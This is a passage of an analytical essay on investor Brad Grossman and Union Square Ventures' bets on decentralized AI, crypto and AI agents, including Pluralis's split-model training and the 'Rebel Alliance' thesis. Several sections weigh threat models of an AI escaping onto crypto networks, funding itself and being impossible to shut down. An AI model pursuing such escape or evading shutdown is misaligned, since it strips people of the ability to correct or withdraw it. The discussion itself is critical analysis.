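Grossman may have overstated how hard such a system would be to shut down. Most blockchains are far too slow to run a large AI model because many computers repeat the same calculation. The model would have to run on powerful chips elsewhere, whose owners could unplug them. Still, finding and persuading thousands of owners in different countries would be much harder than calling one company.

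### Is "through" the only way?

Grossman ended the essay by arguing that "the only way out is through". He reasoned that because the benefits of AI and crypto are real, money and effort will keep flowing into both, and society will complete the shift to digital technology whatever anyone does. He concluded that the people involved must invent new controls suited to digital technology. He wished he had more concrete suggestions for such controls, and wrote that USV was looking to understand and fund them.

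Part of this is reasonable as a prediction. If the benefits are large and many countries and companies can pursue them, no single investor or government can stop the whole process.

Even if Grossman's description is accurate, there is more than one way through. Societies can adopt a technology quickly in some uses and slowly in others, or keep two technologies apart. Grossman's worst case is a reason to keep crypto and AI apart, since he thought crypto would make an escaped AI harder to stop. Someone who accepted his whole description could decide to develop both and still keep powerful AI systems off networks that can't be shut down. He didn't consider this option. He also treated the flow of capital as if no one controlled it, although USV is one of the firms that decide where it goes.

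Perez's history supports the conclusion less than it seems to. In each earlier revolution, people could make mistakes with railways or cars, see the damage and change the rules. Regulation 2.0 also relied on starting with relaxed rules and correcting problems quickly. In the worst case Grossman described, people can no longer correct anything, so the controls would have to exist beforehand. His conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on safeguards he couldn't yet name.

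### What has changed since 2023

Part of the worst case Grossman feared in 2023 was software that can spend money on its own, and USV now wants to invest in such software. A 2026 USV post describes x402, a protocol that lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) pay for things online without a human approving each step. People still set up and fund the agents, so this is a long way from an AI system that supports itself.

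In *The Rebel Alliance*, a June 2026 USV post on the market for agents, Grossman names payments and identity among the areas he wants to fund. Cryptographic identity, which would let a website check which agent it is dealing with, is perhaps the closest he has come to the digital controls he called for. He presents it as a way to make transactions reliable. He also says companies need security and audit trails before they rely on agents, but he doesn't discuss losing control of AI.

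In 2023 Grossman complained that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was treating all digital tokens as securities, which would put them under the same law as stocks. By August 2025, when he released his interview with Lader and Ammori, he thought the policy climate for crypto was starting to improve.

Grossman doesn't appear to have published a position on how governments should regulate AI, or to have applied his idea of trading data for freedom to AI companies. He came closest in the 2023 essay, where he cited governments' efforts to limit AI research as a sign that industrial-era institutions were unequipped for the technology, but he didn't say which limits, if any, he would accept. In his 2025 interview with Tech:NYC, he said he wanted more people to have access to AI models, share control of them and see how they work. He was explaining his investment in Pluralis, which trains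 models across many owners' computers, and didn't say what the law should require.

Some of his podcast guests have been more specific. Komoroske argued that rules about how software may use a person's data should travel with the data, and warned about the security of current AI tools. Benet discussed using blockchains to govern AI agents. Grossman hasn't adopted either idea as his own policy.

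## What does he invest in now, and why?

Grossman is still a partner at USV. The newsletter 321 Converge, which covers AI and crypto, called him a partner in mid-2026, and USV listed him as an author on its home page in November. He told Tech:NYC in 2025 that he invests in many fields, like everyone at the firm, but is most drawn to infrastructure networks, "both real-world and digital."

In the same interview he described three funds. The core fund can back a company in any field, and the climate fund concentrates on renewable energy and adapting to climate change. USV usually invests $2 million to $8 million from these two funds in a company's seed round (its first sizable outside funding) or its Series A (the larger round that typically follows). It leads or co-leads most of these rounds, which means it negotiates the price and terms. The third, the Opportunity Fund, invests $10 million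 to $20 million in later-stage companies.

The separate climate fund may not last. USV raised $200 million for its second climate fund in 2022, according to *Union Square Ventures Announces New $200M Climate Fund* (2022), a notice from Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that helped set up the fund. The investor directory F4 Fund now reports that USV is merging its energy investing into the core fund.

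### Bitcoin as a set of standards

Grossman went from policy adviser to investor partly because of Bitcoin. USV began to study it closely in early 2012, when he and his colleagues came to see it as a set of open standards as well as a kind of money.

An open standard isn't necessarily a good investment. No one owns HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages, and the companies that made fortunes on the early web built on top of it. But Bitcoin came with its own currency, so people who bought coins early could profit if the network became popular. USV recalls that in the early 2000s it expected applications to capture most of the value, and that after Bitcoin it looked to the open-source protocols underneath them.

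USV has invested in both platforms and crypto networks. USV's *Companies*, its list of investments, includes Coinbase (2013), which is a platform in Grossman's sense because it trades and stores cryptocurrency for its customers. The list also includes tokens of Polygon (2022), a crypto network that other developers build on.

By 2025 the firm had grown more careful about tokens. In USV's published highlights from its annual meeting that year, an unnamed speaker expected investors to price crypto networks increasingly on their revenue. The speaker warned of a "substantial re-rating" for networks whose finances are weak or have no connection to their token, which means a token can be a poor investment even if its protocol is useful.

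### Which investments are his?

Investor directories tend to credit Grossman with his whole firm's portfolio. VCBeast, for example, counts Zynga, MongoDB and Cloudflare among his notable investments. USV had already backed Zynga and MongoDB when he joined, and it invested in Cloudflare in 2013, when his job was policy. His author page at USV is a better guide, because it shows which companies he has written about for the firm. Four stand out:

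- Glow (2024) pays crypto tokens to people who install solar power. USV bought tokens in it, not shares.
- Recall (2025) runs markets that rank AI models by how well they perform. USV connected it to an earlier investment, 3Box Labs, whose network lets crypto applications share data.
- Pluralis Research (2025) wants to train large AI models on computers that belong to many different people.
- Tasklet, the subject of Grossman's *Tasklet* (2026), makes AI agents that carry out routine office work.

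Glow and Pluralis both offer strangers money to supply something a company would normally buy for itself, solar panels in Glow's case and computing power in Pluralis's.

### Pluralis: a model in pieces

Alexander Long, a former AI engineer at Amazon, started Pluralis in December 2023. On March 19, 2025, the company announced $7.6 million in funding, led by USV and the crypto investment firm CoinFund. *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the investors received shares and a right to tokens if the company ever issues any. Pluralis had eight researchers and no product. Grossman told Tech:NYC that Pluralis excited him because it combined two of the biggest ideas in technology, AI and decentralized networks.

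*A Third Path* (Long, 2025) argues that so-called open-source AI isn't really open. Meta published the weights (trained parameters) of its LLaMA models, but outsiders couldn't see the training data or help make the next version. They also depended on Meta's continued generosity, which was a fair worry because Meta has pulled back from its open-source strategy, according to *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026).

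A large language model is a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the one before. Other projects that train models over the internet give every participant a full copy, so the model can't be larger than a participant's machine can hold. Protocol Learning, Long's method, gives each participant only some of the layers. In simplified form, a training step goes like this:

1. The first computer runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results to the second.
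2. Each computer in turn does the same, until the last one produces the model's predictions and measures how wrong they are.
3. Correction signals travel back along the chain, and each computer uses them to adjust its own layers.

Sending data between the computers is the slow part. Long puts each transfer at tens to hundreds of megabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second takes eight seconds to send 100 megabytes, while a data center link a thousand times faster takes less than a hundredth of a second. A chain of ten home computers would make 18 transfers per step, nine in each direction, which would take almost two and a half minutes, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. The computers can work on several batches at once to fill the waiting time, but the slow links still limit how fast they can train the model.

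Long called this an unsolved research problem when he raised the money. He had heard that a senior engineer at a leading lab thought his plan would break "training physics". USV expected the first shared training runs within months.

Splitting the model would also let the network pay contributors. Nobody holds all the layers, so nobody can take the finished model and run it elsewhere for less. Customers have to use it through the network, which shares their payments among the people who supplied computing power, data or design work. Long thinks payment is essential because volunteers will never provide enough computing power to match the leading labs. A researcher with a good idea but no money could offer chip owners a share in the future model.

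USV calls this "Actually Open AI", which is only partly accurate. More people can take part in training, but nobody can download the resulting model, run it privately or alter it, as they could with an open-weight model. Long accepts these restrictions as necessary for paying contributors. It may also be difficult to keep the pieces of the model apart, because a wealthy participant could join under many names and collect them all. A competitor could also train its own model on the network's answers.

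### Are several AI systems safer than one?

In the announcement, USV also argues that spreading out the development and control of advanced AI would make it safer. It quotes Grossman's colleague Albert Wenger, who thinks that having no artificial superintelligences (AI systems that far exceed human abilities) would be safest, that "the least safe number is 1", and that the odds improve as the number grows.

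The argument works best as a warning about concentrated power. If there were only one superintelligent system, no equal could resist it or the company that controlled it. If there were several, the others might notice and oppose one that turned against people.

It works less well for accidents. Suppose each system independently had a 5% chance of becoming dangerous. With ten systems, the chance that at least one would become dangerous is about 40%. More systems make people safer only if the good ones can contain a bad one. The systems might also fail together, since developers train them on similar data with similar methods. USV doesn't discuss either problem in its announcement.

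Pluralis also comes uncomfortably close to the danger Grossman described in his 2023 essay, an AI on a crypto network that funds itself and that nobody can shut down. A Protocol Learning model would have no single owner, run on machines in many places, and earn the money that keeps those machines connected. It would still stop working if every computer holding a particular piece went offline, so the network would need spare copies of each piece.

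But unless the designers build in some emergency control, no company could withdraw a model that turned out to help people make weapons, and a government would have nobody it could order to withdraw it. Long says his approach allows much better auditing than published weights do. Auditing may help people find a problem, but it doesn't let anyone switch the model off.

### The Rebel Alliance

Pluralis is a bet against the big labs' control of models. *The Rebel Alliance*, USV's June 2026 post, extends that bet to everything an AI agent needs. USV lists the post on Grossman's author page, and 321 Converge credits it to him alone. He may have had co-authors, because the top item on USV's home page in November, which may be this post, listed him with Rebecca Kaden, Michael Mignano and Fred Wilson. The post is written in the firm's voice throughout.

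USV first used the name a year earlier, in 2025, for a post about who should control what AI systems remember about their users. USV's *Writing* lists Zoe Weinberg and Matt Hawes of the fund ex/ante as co-authors, and 321 Converge lists Grace Carney as the USV author.

The 2026 post argues against what USV calls the "Fat Models" thesis, the idea that whoever controls the best model can own every layer above it. USV thinks investors already assume this, since they value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each and Google at more than $4 trillion.

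Its first evidence is historical. Personal computers broke up IBM's mainframe business, the web weakened Microsoft's hold on the desktop, and the internet did the same to the telephone companies' networks. Android runs on more than 70% of smartphones, despite the power of Apple's integrated design. Many companies worth billions of dollars were built on Amazon's cloud computing service.

These cases show that integrated companies rarely keep everything, but they don't show that power stays spread out afterwards. Microsoft became a giant because the personal computer broke up IBM's business. The web then helped create Google, which owns Android and is now one of the companies the post argues against. Apple and Amazon have done very well with other businesses around them. If AI follows this pattern, independent companies will have plenty of room, and one of them may become the next giant.

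The post then names four forces that it thinks favor independent companies now:

- Models compete. Until recently most teams used the best one at any price, but they have started to choose cheaper ones and to combine several.
- Agents have too many uses for one company to build the best product for each.
- Businesses are moving from experiments to daily operations, so they want audit trails, control over costs and where their data is stored, and the ability to change suppliers.
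- Agents work across many systems. One that reads a patient's data, checks drug interactions and suggests a treatment might use half a dozen, and USV argues that this forces their owners to provide open interfaces.

The wish to change suppliers is the most convincing of these, since a bank or hospital has good reasons not to depend on one vendor. Open interfaces are less certain because the owner of a system can refuse to give an outside agent access or charge for it, much as some vendors of city software charged extra for each connection before Open311.

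### How far ahead are the leading models?

USV says that in independent tests, the leading models are ahead by "single-digit points" on the work that matters commercially. It doesn't name the tests or the models compared, so a reader can't check the figure. A few points also matter more for some jobs than others. A slightly weaker model may be good enough to sort email, but in a long task, where one mistake can spoil everything after it, a small difference in reliability can matter a lot.

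Spending figures give the post some support. According to 321 Converge, businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications and $12.5 billion on the models underneath. The newsletter doesn't give the share of application spending that went to the big labs' own products.

Cost is also pushing some buyers away from the leading models. Dotan reported in June 2026 that companies were shocked by their AI bills and reconsidering open models. Mignano told him that everyone from startup founders to the heads of large public companies was thinking about it. But Chinese open models such as Qwen and Kimi had become the default for startups around the world, well ahead of Western ones. A startup that leaves the big American labs may end up depending on a Chinese lab.

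Even equally good AI models wouldn't guarantee competition, as Long argues using the example of Standard Oil. Over thirty years, kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 cents and its quality became uniform, yet Standard Oil gained a complete monopoly because it controlled distribution. Long worries that large technology companies already control distribution for AI through the products people use every day.

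USV's follow-up post, *Consumer Rebellion*, takes the opposite view, that competition among models gives the makers of new apps more choice and lower prices. Both views could be true in different markets. Software developers compare models and switch, whereas many consumers will use whatever comes with their phone.

### Identity, payments and USV's stake

The post lists seven areas in which USV is looking for companies:

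- orchestration, or tools for managing many agents at once
- harnesses, the software that connects a model to the outside world
- memory that several agents can share
- browsers, both for agents to use the web and for people to deal with their agents
- routing, which sends each request to a suitable model at the right cost
- identity for agents
- payments by agents, including very small ones

Identity and payments matter more as agents begin to act for people. Mike Blandina, an executive at the data company Snowflake, argues that companies often can't trace an agent's mistake back to the agent's creator, its permissions or the data it used. The newsletter 321 Converge, which summarizes his argument, adds that when a person buys something, the intention, authority and liability all belong to that person, but an agent separates them. It predicts that proving an agent's authority will become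 a more valuable business than the model, and that insurers will settle how to prove it when they price agents' mistakes.

USV's sense of urgency rests partly on a shaky statistic. The post says that agents' web traffic has passed human traffic for the first time. 321 Converge cites a Cloudflare figure of 57.4%, but that is for all automated traffic, including older kinds of bots such as search engine crawlers. If USV relied on the same figure, it overstated agents' traffic.

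Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Cloudflare also released products for agents in the year before the post, and they already have the customers. 321 Converge concedes that they may well win in payments, but argues that proof of authority is different because one company's private records won't suit an agent that deals with a dozen services.

USV has a direct financial interest in the argument. The post says the firm is "actively investing across this stack" and invites founders to get in touch. Pluralis, Recall and Tasklet all fit the stack it describes, while USV lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among its companies. An early-round check would buy little of either now, since $8 million is less than 0.001% of $1 trillion. The investor Bill Gurley told Dotan more generally, "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen."

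A few very successful specialists would repay the firm's investors even if the thesis proved only partly right and the big labs kept most of the market. The firm has also backed the other side in payments and identity, investing in Cloudflare in 2013 and Stripe in 2014.
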